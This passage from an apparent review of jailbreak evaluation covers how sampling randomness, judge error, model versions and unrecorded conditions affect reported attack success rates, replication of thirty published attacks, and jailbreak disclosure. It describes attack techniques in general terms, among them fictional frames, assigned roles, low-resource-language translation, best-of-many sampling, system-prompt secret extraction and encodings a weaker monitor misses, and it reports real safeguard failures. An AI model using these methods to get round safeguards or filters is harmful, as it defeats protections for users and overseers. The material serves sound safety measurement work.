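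This is evidence against both simple rules, but it doesn't show that capability has no effect. Companies with the most capable models may also invest the most in safeguards, which would produce a positive trend even if capability itself had no effect. Large differences in safeguards could also hide a real effect of capability. The competition targeted agents, so the result may not apply to ordinary chat.

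Individual comparisons give mixed evidence on whether more capable models are more secure. The attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* succeeded 74.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, although GPT-4o is much more capable. In F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), a security company's monthly ranking, Fable entered at the top for both capability and security, but one model is not enough to establish a trend.

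The institute attributes most of the differences to how much effort companies put into safeguards. It compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to break the first model's safeguards on biological requests, but more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the second's. This comparison alone doesn't show whether effort or capability explains the difference, because both may have increased in those six months.

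Comparisons within a single model are more informative because the model's general capability stays the same and can't explain differences in the results. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Safeguards aimed specifically at biology can explain this thirtyfold difference. Part of it may also come from the requests themselves, since the institute notes that categories with few legitimate uses are easier to defend without hindering ordinary users.

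The same team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak one company's latest model and five hours to jailbreak another's. On these figures, the subject of the request mattered more than the company, so a claim that a model is "hard to jailbreak" is incomplete unless it specifies the subject. Davies calls attack time a rough metric, and it depends on what the testers already know. The institute's report also includes no measure of effort to compare with robustness, so its explanation remains an informed judgement.

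A more capable model can make a product less secure if the filter does not improve with it. The institute gives the example of an attacker who writes in a language or encoding that the main model understands but a weaker monitoring model does not. The failure depends on the gap between the two models, and a company could create that gap by upgrading the main model and keeping the old filter.

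## Repeated runs, scoring and sampling

Many of the experiments described so far used one response per prompt. A model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so part of the difference between two prompts or two models may be due to chance. Scoring adds more variation, because a judge may not give the same response the same label every time.

### Where the randomness comes from

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature and makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of the result. Suppose only two opening tokens are possible. At a temperature of 1, the one that begins a refusal has a 95% chance and the one that begins a helpful answer has a 5% chance, so the odds are 19 to 1 in favor of refusal. Halving the temperature squares these odds, which cuts the chance of the helpful opening to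 about 0.3%. Doubling the temperature takes their square root, which raises it to about 19%.

The software makes its random choices with an algorithm whose output depends entirely on a starting number, the seed. The same seed and the same probabilities always give the same tokens. However, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed does not prevent small numerical differences in the probabilities.

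Responses can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score, because the scores themselves can differ between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

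Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to how servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software splits up long sums. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that if the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen. The rest of the response may then diverge. Research cited in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that the type and number of chips and the number format also affect outputs at temperature zero.

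Developers can prevent the batch effect by fixing the order of the additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that does this, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

Batching seldom changes whether a model refuses a prompt. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared responses to the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature zero. In three small models, automated scoring found a change in 0.51% of the safety results. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand and judged only 17 genuine. The others were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different decision. Kadadekar estimates the corrected rate at about 0.16%, though this relies on one reviewer's judgments.

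Kadadekar also reran 55 cases in which the score had changed, including some from tests of general ability. The change recurred in 22 with standard software and in none with software that keeps the order of the additions fixed. Across 15 models, the rate of change ranged from 0% to 2.39%, and compliance turned into refusal about twice as often as the reverse. Batching can therefore make an occasional failure impossible to reproduce, but on this evidence it is a minor cause of replication problems.

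### How often the decision changes

Random sampling has a larger effect. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, without jailbreaks. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows how many requests "flipped", meaning their five responses at the same temperature did not all get the same label.

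| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The 7.8% at temperature zero is far above Kadadekar's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. Larsen counted any disagreement among five responses as a flip and used three labels, so a change from refusal to a hedged answer counted. The judge also caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. For 154 requests, the model's five responses were identical to the last character, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of these sets.

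On average, 24.9% of requests flipped within their 20 responses. This falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal, so more than half of the flips were between refusal and partial compliance. Many flips also involved requests whose harm is debatable. Of the 112 requests related to copyright, 89.3% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. The same was true of 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

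A higher temperature made the decisions less consistent without making the models more compliant on average. Full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, perhaps because some responses were too incoherent to help.

Larsen also tested how often a single response had the same label as the majority of the 20 responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did 92.5% of the time. Among responses at the same temperature, the agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

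The 92.5% is the rate of agreement with the majority label, so it measures how well a single test identifies a model's usual behaviour, not the share of failures that the test detects. Suppose a model gives harmful help in three of 20 responses to a request. The majority label is refusal, so a single run that ends in refusal counts as correct, and one that reveals the harmful answer counts as an error. Rare failures therefore barely affect the agreement rate.

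### What a few clean runs can rule out

Larsen recommends at least three responses per request, with more at high temperatures and ten when a test combines several temperatures. That may be enough to find the usual response, but it is far too few to find a rare one. If each response has a 2% chance of being harmful, three responses will all be harmless 94% of the time (0.98³), and ten will all be harmless 82% of the time.

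The same reasoning shows what a series of clean runs can rule out. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is inaccurate for very small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

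| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance of missing a 2% failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 94% |
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 20 | 14% | 67% |
| 100 | 3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Practically zero |

In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 pairings of model and request produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses. Any one of the other 3,050 could still plausibly have a failure rate of up to 14%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a test with 100 responses for each combination of prompt and temperature. Harmful responses appeared at every temperature, and the paper warns against relying on three or fewer samples.

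The paper also concludes that testing with few samples systematically underestimates risk, but this is true only of some risks. Sampling one response to each of 1,000 requests gives an unbiased estimate of their average failure rate, but it cannot show which requests are dangerous or how likely a failure becomes when a user keeps trying.

For a company with many users, the expected number of failures may be more useful than a failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticises earlier work for not estimating this number. After 1,000 runs without a failure, a rate of 0.3% is still plausible, which would mean 300 failures in 100,000 similar requests.

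Chance can also make a real failure seem irreproducible. If a prompt gets harmful help 20% of the time, someone who tries it five times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing only refusals. Chance can also make a failure seem to require a combination of conditions when it doesn't. Suppose a prompt gets harmful help half the time, with or without an assigned role. Someone who runs it once with the role and once without has a 25% chance of getting harmful help only with the role, and may conclude that the role was essential.

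### The best of many attempts

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
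| 5% | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% |

The last column comes from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, which Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. One method had an attack success rate of 0.89 and the other 0.31. But the first sampled 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 generation settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The second sampled only one response per request. With 392 attempts, a request that succeeds only 1% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once, so we can't tell from the two rates which method is better.

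Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repeated sampling without a jailbreak. They sent 160 published requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on this model, and many of the others were below 60%. A jailbreak that gets 50 attempts should therefore be judged against 50 attempts with the plain request.

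The 83% does not mean that the model readily gave dangerous help, because the temperature was unusually high, the judge differed from the one used in the earlier study, and some of the requests were hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly violate the relevant policy in only one case.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test on Llama 2-7B with 50 AdvBench requests, at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none of their three scoring methods detected a success. With 100 responses per request, the method with the lowest result detected at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal manual check gave a figure of about 42%.

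These results are compatible. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, a 50% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would correspond to about 0.7% per attempt. At that rate, a test with one response to each of the 50 requests would produce no successes 71% of the time.

The formula holds for only one request at a time, because a model is more likely to answer some requests than others. Two models could each comply with 20% of harmful requests on the first attempt but respond differently to repetition. One always answers the same 20 requests out of 100 and never answers the rest, so repeating them doesn't help an attacker. The other has a 20% chance of answering any request on each attempt, so after 49 attempts at each request it will almost certainly have answered all 100.

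Chouldechova and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in Llama 2 13B Chat as they raised the temperature. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed. Some requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which was enough to produce a success within 49 attempts.

Putting an average one-shot rate into the formula therefore tends to overestimate the best-of-k rate. Nguyen and colleagues found that a fictional-scenario attack on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 32% of requests with one response and 66% with five, whereas the formula predicts 85% with five. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for differences between requests by giving each its own probability of success. It estimates the distribution of these probabilities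 from a few attempts per request, then uses that distribution to estimate the success rate for a larger number of attempts.

### How repetition can hide a combination

Best-of-k rates also distort tests of whether conditions interact. In the invented example from the start, harmful compliance was 2% for a bare request, 10% with a role, 12% with a fictional setting and 60% with both. If every request had exactly these rates, ten attempts at each request would give the following results.

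| | No assigned role | Assigned role |
|---|---|---|
| No fictional setting | 18% | 65% |
| Fictional setting | 72% | Over 99% |

On a single attempt, the role added 8 percentage points without the setting and 48 with it. Over ten attempts, it added 47 points without the setting and 28 with it. The model and prompts were the same, but the failure went from rare to common under each condition alone, and the two conditions now look like substitutes.

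If a condition is strictly necessary for a failure, the failure rate without it stays at zero however many attempts are made. But a rate that is merely low rises when a study keeps the best of several attempts, so two studies of the same frame can disagree about whether a failure is conjunctive simply because one sampled once and the other kept the best of ten.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss real successes or count failed attempts as successes. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the judge will report on average:

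reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

In the paper's example, two systems have the same true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. The judge's error rates on each system can be calculated from these figures. Here t is the share of successful attempts that the judge marks as successes, and f is the share of failed attempts that it marks as successes. When half of all attempts succeed, the accuracy is the average of t and 1 − f, so t − f must be 0.6. The reported rate is the average of t and f.

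| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes recognised | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attempts counted as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge is stricter with System A, but its overall accuracy doesn't show the difference. A larger test would only measure the same distorted rates more precisely. Researchers need the judge's two error rates separately for each model and each kind of attack. With these, they can calculate the true failure rate as (reported rate − f) / (t − f), where t is the share of actual failures the judge flags and f is the share of safe responses it flags by mistake.

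Changing the judge that scores attacks can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

Counting failed attacks as successes matters most when real successes are rare. FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. If those error rates applied to a system with a true attack success rate of 1%, the measured rate would be about 3%, and three quarters of the counted successes would be false. An apparent safeguard failure that nobody can reproduce may therefore be a scoring error.

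With repeated sampling, these mistakes affect more requests. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false-success rate of 1% would report at least one success for 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, even if no response was harmful. This assumes that the errors are independent. If the judge repeats the same mistake on the same few requests, fewer requests will be affected.

They found a large difference between judges in their own tests of eight kinds of attack on three small models. They scored the results in three ways. A keyword rule counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier scored how risky each response was. Another model, Qwen3-30B, used a published rubric to score whether each response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

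| Test | Keyword rule | Classifier | Model with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Requests translated into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Plain requests to Llama 2, 100 responses each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, but last under the rubric. The researchers checked the 50 final responses that a scoring model had selected from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, so much of the attack's apparent success was spurious. The classifier gave higher scores than the rubric for translated requests but lower scores for fictional ones, so no fixed correction would convert one score into the other.

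The rubric may not be right in every case. Nguyen and colleagues did not check Qwen3-30B's judgements against independent human labels, and some of the attacks used the same model to write or select prompts. In the 100-response test, their manual check largely agreed with the rubric, but they describe that check as subjective.

They recommend that researchers also score the same responses repeatedly, and with irrelevant changes such as different formatting, to see whether the verdict changes. They did not run this test on their own harmfulness judges, but Larsen's data include a version of it. Larsen's judge gave different labels to 0.44% of identical response pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge was therefore about eight times as inconsistent on Qwen's responses, which could make Qwen's refusals look less stable than they are.

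## Attempts to reproduce reported failures

Random sampling and inconsistent judges can keep a failure from showing up again even when nothing else has changed. People who try to reproduce a published failure usually change other conditions as well, often without knowing it. What a failed attempt shows depends on how closely they matched the original conditions.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and extending

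Suppose a report claims that a certain kind of frame got a bookshop's assistant to name the murderer in 30 of 40 detective novels. The most direct check is a rerun, sending the same 40 messages to the same version of the assistant with the same settings. In a rebuild, the replicator writes a new frame from the description alone and tries it on the same assistant. An extension tests the claim on other novels or another shop's assistant.

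If a replicator makes enough attempts to rule out chance and still cannot reproduce a failure, that casts doubt on the original observation. Either an unrecorded condition has changed, or the original tester or judge made a mistake.

A failed rebuild has more possible explanations, because the description may omit what made the frame work or the replicator may have misread it. Rerunning the original messages helps to separate these explanations. If those messages still work and the rebuilt frame doesn't, the original observation was correct and the problem is in the description or the rebuild.

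A failed extension limits how widely the original result applies but doesn't contradict it. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* reported a 79% success rate on GPT-4 for translated requests. Nguyen and colleagues measured 2.7% with their rubric, but this doesn't show that the 79% was wrong, because they used different models and a different judge. They also state that they did not set out to reproduce the original papers' scores.

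A successful rerun confirms only that the original messages work. A rebuild that succeeds gives more evidence about the cause, because the new frame only has to match the original in what the description mentions.

### Thirty published attacks

Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks with Jailbreak Foundry, a system in which one language model plans the implementation, a second writes the code and a third checks it. For each attack, they chose a result from the original paper's main table, preferring results for the most recent GPT model tested. They used the same requests, model, attack settings and, where feasible, judge as the original paper.

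On average, the rebuilt attacks had success rates 0.26 percentage points higher than the published rates. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in that average, so the mean absolute gap of 5.7 points better reflects the typical difference. Individual gaps range from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it.

| Rebuilt rate compared with the published rate | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
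| More than 10 points lower | 2 |
| 5 to 10 points lower | 5 |
| Within 5 points | 18 |
| 5 to 10 points higher | 1 |
| More than 10 points higher | 4 |

In a test with 50 requests, a gap of 5.7 percentage points is about three requests. Three of the gaps listed in the paper don't match the rates beside them, but correcting them raises the mean absolute gap only to 5.9 points.

The largest drop from a published success rate to a rebuilt one was from 72% to 56%. The lowest success rate for any rebuilt attack was 42%, and the published rate for that attack was 41.6%. These results are strong evidence against the view that published jailbreak results rarely replicate.

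Two versions of an attack could have similar averages but succeed on different requests. Fang and colleagues compared the original and rebuilt versions of one attack on three requests. Both versions succeeded on the same two and failed on the third after all 20 permitted attempts. This is reassuring, but three requests are too few to show that the versions generally agree.

### Help from code and repairs

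The 30 attacks come from 26 papers, four of which contributed two variants each. The researchers considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, another public collection of harmful requests, but this rule doesn't determine which of the eligible papers they chose. They reproduced headline results, which are averages over many requests. A single striking response from everyday use might be much harder to reproduce.

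The system could consult the original authors' code for 22 of the attacks. Its versions of those attacks averaged 2.0 points above the published rate, while the eight it built from the paper alone averaged 4.5 points below it. The difference is modest, and it may not be due to the code, because the two groups contain different attacks.

To test how much access to an attack's code helps replication, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without it. The mean success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. One attack with a published rate of 100% reached 100% again with the code but only about 51% without it. The code mainly supplied defaults and other low-level details that the papers left out. The researchers chose these five attacks partly for their large gains in the main results, so the average benefit may be smaller for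 other attacks.

Even with the code available, the result depended on which model was used to interpret the paper. When the researchers used a different planning model, the success rate of the same attack fell from 100% to 46%. A second attack's rate fell from 72.4% to 54%, while a third's rose slightly. Someone who saw only the 46% figure could have concluded that the original result was exaggerated, when the fault was in the reimplementation.

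The procedure also made low results more likely to match the published ones. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published success rate, the researchers had another system look for faults and repair them, and kept the repair unless it lowered the success rate. They did this for six attacks, which cut the average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. They had no equivalent step for attacks that exceeded their published rates, although four did so by 13.5 to 20 points. The attack with the largest excess retried more persistently than the original, so it wasn't quite the same method.

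The repairs brought the reproduced rates closer to the published ones, but most of the published results would have replicated reasonably well without them. Undoing the repairs would leave the reproduced rates between one and two points below the published rates on average and raise the mean absolute gap to about 7.5 points.

GPT-4o also replaced the original judge when that judge was unavailable or impractical to use, including for three attacks that people had originally scored.

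### Conditions that go unrecorded

Replicators often can't tell exactly which model a paper used. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 53 (73.6%) gave too little detail to identify the exact model, and another nine gave only part of the detail needed. None of the papers discussed the problem. Many of them are about using language models for security work, not about jailbreaks, but replicators face the same difficulty with both.

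Evertz and colleagues measured how much the model version matters. They put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. The attempts succeeded 4.6% of the time on one snapshot, or dated release, of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time on a later one, so an update can weaken a safeguard as well as strengthen it. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the success rate differed by less than two percentage points between snapshots. Most of Fang and colleagues' rebuilds used those two models, which may be one reason imprecise model names had little effect on the results.

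Open-weight models also vary because people often shrink them by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Evertz and colleagues tested two distributions of the same models.

| Model and distribution | Full precision | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 18.2% | 15.5% | 69.5% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 19.4% | 58.2% | 67.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 6.1% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 11.2% | 29.6% | 13.9% |

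Even "CodeLlama 7B at 4 bits" is not a precise enough description, since it covers key-leak rates of both 15.5% and 58.2%. The paper suggests that heavily compressed models are more vulnerable, but Llama 2 in the Ollama distribution was least vulnerable at 2 bits. These figures measure leaking a key, which differs from giving harmful help, so they show that the version can matter but not how much it changes ordinary refusals.

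Differences in system prompts and message formats are also easy to miss. The repair step improved all six attacks except the one that fell from 72% to 56%. That attack's central logic already matched the original code. Fang and colleagues suspect the drop came from differences in the system message, the formatting and the default limit on response length, but they did not test these separately.

Response length can affect scores even when a model's willingness to help stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues recount that HarmBench found lower measured attack success for longer responses and recommended fixing the number of tokens. They suspect that the judge scored longer responses wrongly, since adding text to the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless. Whatever the cause, a replicator who uses a different token limit may get a different success rate from the same prompt.

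An attack's success rate can depend on how many separate searches it runs, as well as how many rounds each search lasts. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that repeatedly rephrases a request. With five separate searches of up to five rounds each, it succeeded on 64% of requests to Vicuna-7B, compared with 16% for a single search of up to five rounds. If a report gives the number of rounds but not the number of searches, a careful replicator could run only one search and get the lower figure. Running five searches also increased the total number of responses, so the experiment can't show whether the separate searches or the additional responses raised the success rate.

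Many reports of chatbot failures quote only the final exchange, but the tests with shuffled and shortened dialogues showed that compliance can depend on the earlier turns.

Filters can change too. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published hate-speech detector whose original paper named its model only as GPT-4. The rebuilt detector caught 82% of hateful posts with one GPT-4 snapshot and 41% with another. If a company used such a detector as an output filter, changing the snapshot could remove an old failure or introduce a new one.

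Developers also patch failures after learning of them, which can prevent others from reproducing them. Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that allowed outsiders to take control of a session. The center's proof of concept worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. A researcher who tried the attack a week later would have seen it fail, although the original finding was correct. These vulnerabilities were not jailbreaks, but patching a jailbreak has the same effect on replication.

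Researchers may withhold a prompt because publishing it could help people cause harm, or because a confidentiality agreement requires them to. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reward programme for biological and similar jailbreaks requires confidentiality for all prompts, responses and findings, and that Anthropic's requires it even for resolved jailbreaks unless the company consents to disclosure. Outsiders then can't rerun the attack, and may not have enough detail to rebuild it.

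### How small mismatches add up

Suppose a failure requires five conditions, and a replicator has an 80% chance of matching each one. If the matches are independent, the chance of matching all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

About two out of three replication attempts would fail even though the original report was true and the replicator usually got each condition right. This estimate doesn't account for chance variation in the responses.

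A replicator's matches to the five original conditions are unlikely to be independent. Someone who has the original code gets many settings right at once, while someone working from a screenshot may get several wrong. If half of replicators have the code and match each condition 95% of the time, and the other half match each one 65% of the time, the average for each condition is still 80%. But the chance of matching all five is about 44%, the average of 0.95⁵ (77%) and 0.65⁵ (12%), compared with 33% if the matches were independent.

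Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A replicator who spends months obtaining the full conversation and settings may find that the developer has since patched the model. If five conditions each match 80% of the time, the chance of matching all of them could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how the conditions are related.

The calculation also assumes that every condition is necessary. In Chowdhury and colleagues' factorial experiment, frames with one part missing still got harmful help for at least half of the requests, so an imperfect match would often have produced a weaker failure rather than none. This may help explain why none of the 30 rebuilt attacks collapsed. Fang and colleagues also matched the conditions far more carefully than the example assumes.

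### What a report can disclose

A description detailed enough to reproduce an attack also gives attackers a working method. Withholding the code offers limited protection, since Fang and colleagues' system rebuilt eight attacks from papers alone, with success rates close to the published ones. Across all 30 attacks, rebuilding took 28 minutes on average. A public report of a serious failure that can still be exploited therefore needs to give less detail than an ordinary paper's methods section.

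The alternative is to give the full material to testers whom a developer, government or independent body has cleared to handle it, and to publish the result of their rerun.

| | For trusted testers | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Complete text, including the system prompt and every turn | Broad kinds of condition, without wording or order |
| Model and product | Exact version, settings, access route and filter signals | Version, dates, access route and general settings |
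| Attempts | Every response, including refusals | Numbers of requests, attempts and successes |
| Scoring | Responses with the judge's labels | The judge, its error rates and results by subject |
| Comparisons | Prompts with parts removed, and the bare requests | Success rates for each comparison |
| Later changes | What the developer changed | Date of the fix and the result of a retest |

Readers can see from the public column whether the reported rate came from one attempt or a hundred, whether bare requests worked nearly as well, and whether an independent tester got a similar result, but they can't use it to reproduce the failure. The reporter can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full text and a secret random string. If the reporter later shows a tester the text and the string, the tester can confirm that the text hasn't changed since the original claim.

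Trusted testers can also investigate questions that ordinary users can't. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave the institute versions of its models trained only to be helpful, and its safety monitor's written reasoning. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. With this kind of access, a tester can determine whether the model or a filter stopped an answer, but the developer has to agree to provide it.

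Many people who find a failure have no suitable place to report it. Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Companies that accept reports may still not check them. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI with redacted evidence in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

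Existing reporting forms often fail to collect the details needed to reproduce a failure. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The researchers built a form that produces a standardised report and can send it to several recipients the reporter chooses. Only six of its fields are compulsory, so a reporter can still omit conditions that matter, and the researchers have not yet measured whether the form speeds up fixes.

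Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose confidentiality agreements that protect full prompts and harmful responses but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period ends. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, they propose an independent organisation that would receive and grade reports and publish statistics. They have an interest in easier disclosure because both have reported or tested for jailbreaks, but they quote the companies' terms directly. In the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, the institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also consider how to adapt disclosure practices from computer security. Professional Security reports that the two bodies have suggested principles for programmes that accept or reward reports of safeguard failures.

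A dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows what can happen when outsiders can't check a claim. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it to obtain information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from public use. The company called the problem a potential narrow jailbreak, and its severity remained in dispute. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* notes that neither side offered much reproducible evidence.

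Anthropic later opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and proposed a common severity scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that participants need not sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand, and Quartz (2026) lists its four measures as capability gain, breadth of that gain, ease of weaponization and discoverability. None of these measures how often a jailbreak can be reproduced, so a severity score would need to come with the number of independent attempts and how many succeeded.

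## Reports from systems in public use

Most people hear about safeguard failures from posted conversations, news articles, lawsuits and company statements. These reports cover situations that experiments rarely reproduce, such as a long series of conversations with someone in distress. But they seldom record all the conditions needed to reproduce the failure, and nobody counts the similar conversations in which nothing went wrong.

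### What a single case can show

A genuine transcript proves that a failure happened at least once, which refutes any claim that the safeguard never fails. It can also show testers a problem they had not thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI described its limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company observed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed, so it paused access and built new tests based on that behaviour.

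A transcript can't show how often a failure happens, because it doesn't record the number of attempts. It also can't show which condition mattered, because it contains only one version of the conversation. Collecting many transcripts solves neither problem if people choose which ones to publish. Suppose customers of the bookshop try 20,000 times to make its assistant reveal the ending of a novel, assigning it a role in half the attempts. If they publish only the successful attempts, readers can't tell how often the assistant reveals the ending or whether the role makes a difference.

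| | No assigned role | Assigned role |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Spoilers | 100 | 100 |
| Share of spoilers that customers post online | 2% | 30% |
| Posted transcripts | 2 | 30 |

The role has no effect, since 1% of attempts to get a spoiler succeed with or without it. But customers find a spoiler funnier when a pirate delivers it, so 30 of the 32 posted transcripts include a role. Someone who read only these transcripts would probably conclude that the role caused the failures. If people prefer to post conversations that are odd in several ways at once, the same selection can make a failure seem to require a combination of conditions when it doesn't.

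Long conversations also appear too often in such collections, because every reply is another chance to fail. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of failing, a conversation with 10 replies has about a 1% chance of containing a failure and one with 500 replies has about a 39% chance, even though the safeguard is equally reliable throughout. Showing that length weakens a safeguard requires comparing the failure rates of early and late replies to similar messages.

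### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, released on August 26, 2025, says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It adds that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent, but many messages later it gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

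OpenAI said it wrote the statement because of "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. Edwards (2025) reports that the statement followed news of a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide that April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT. The parents' claims about the chatbot's part in his death are allegations. OpenAI's statement does not mention the lawsuit, and its hotline example does not describe that case.

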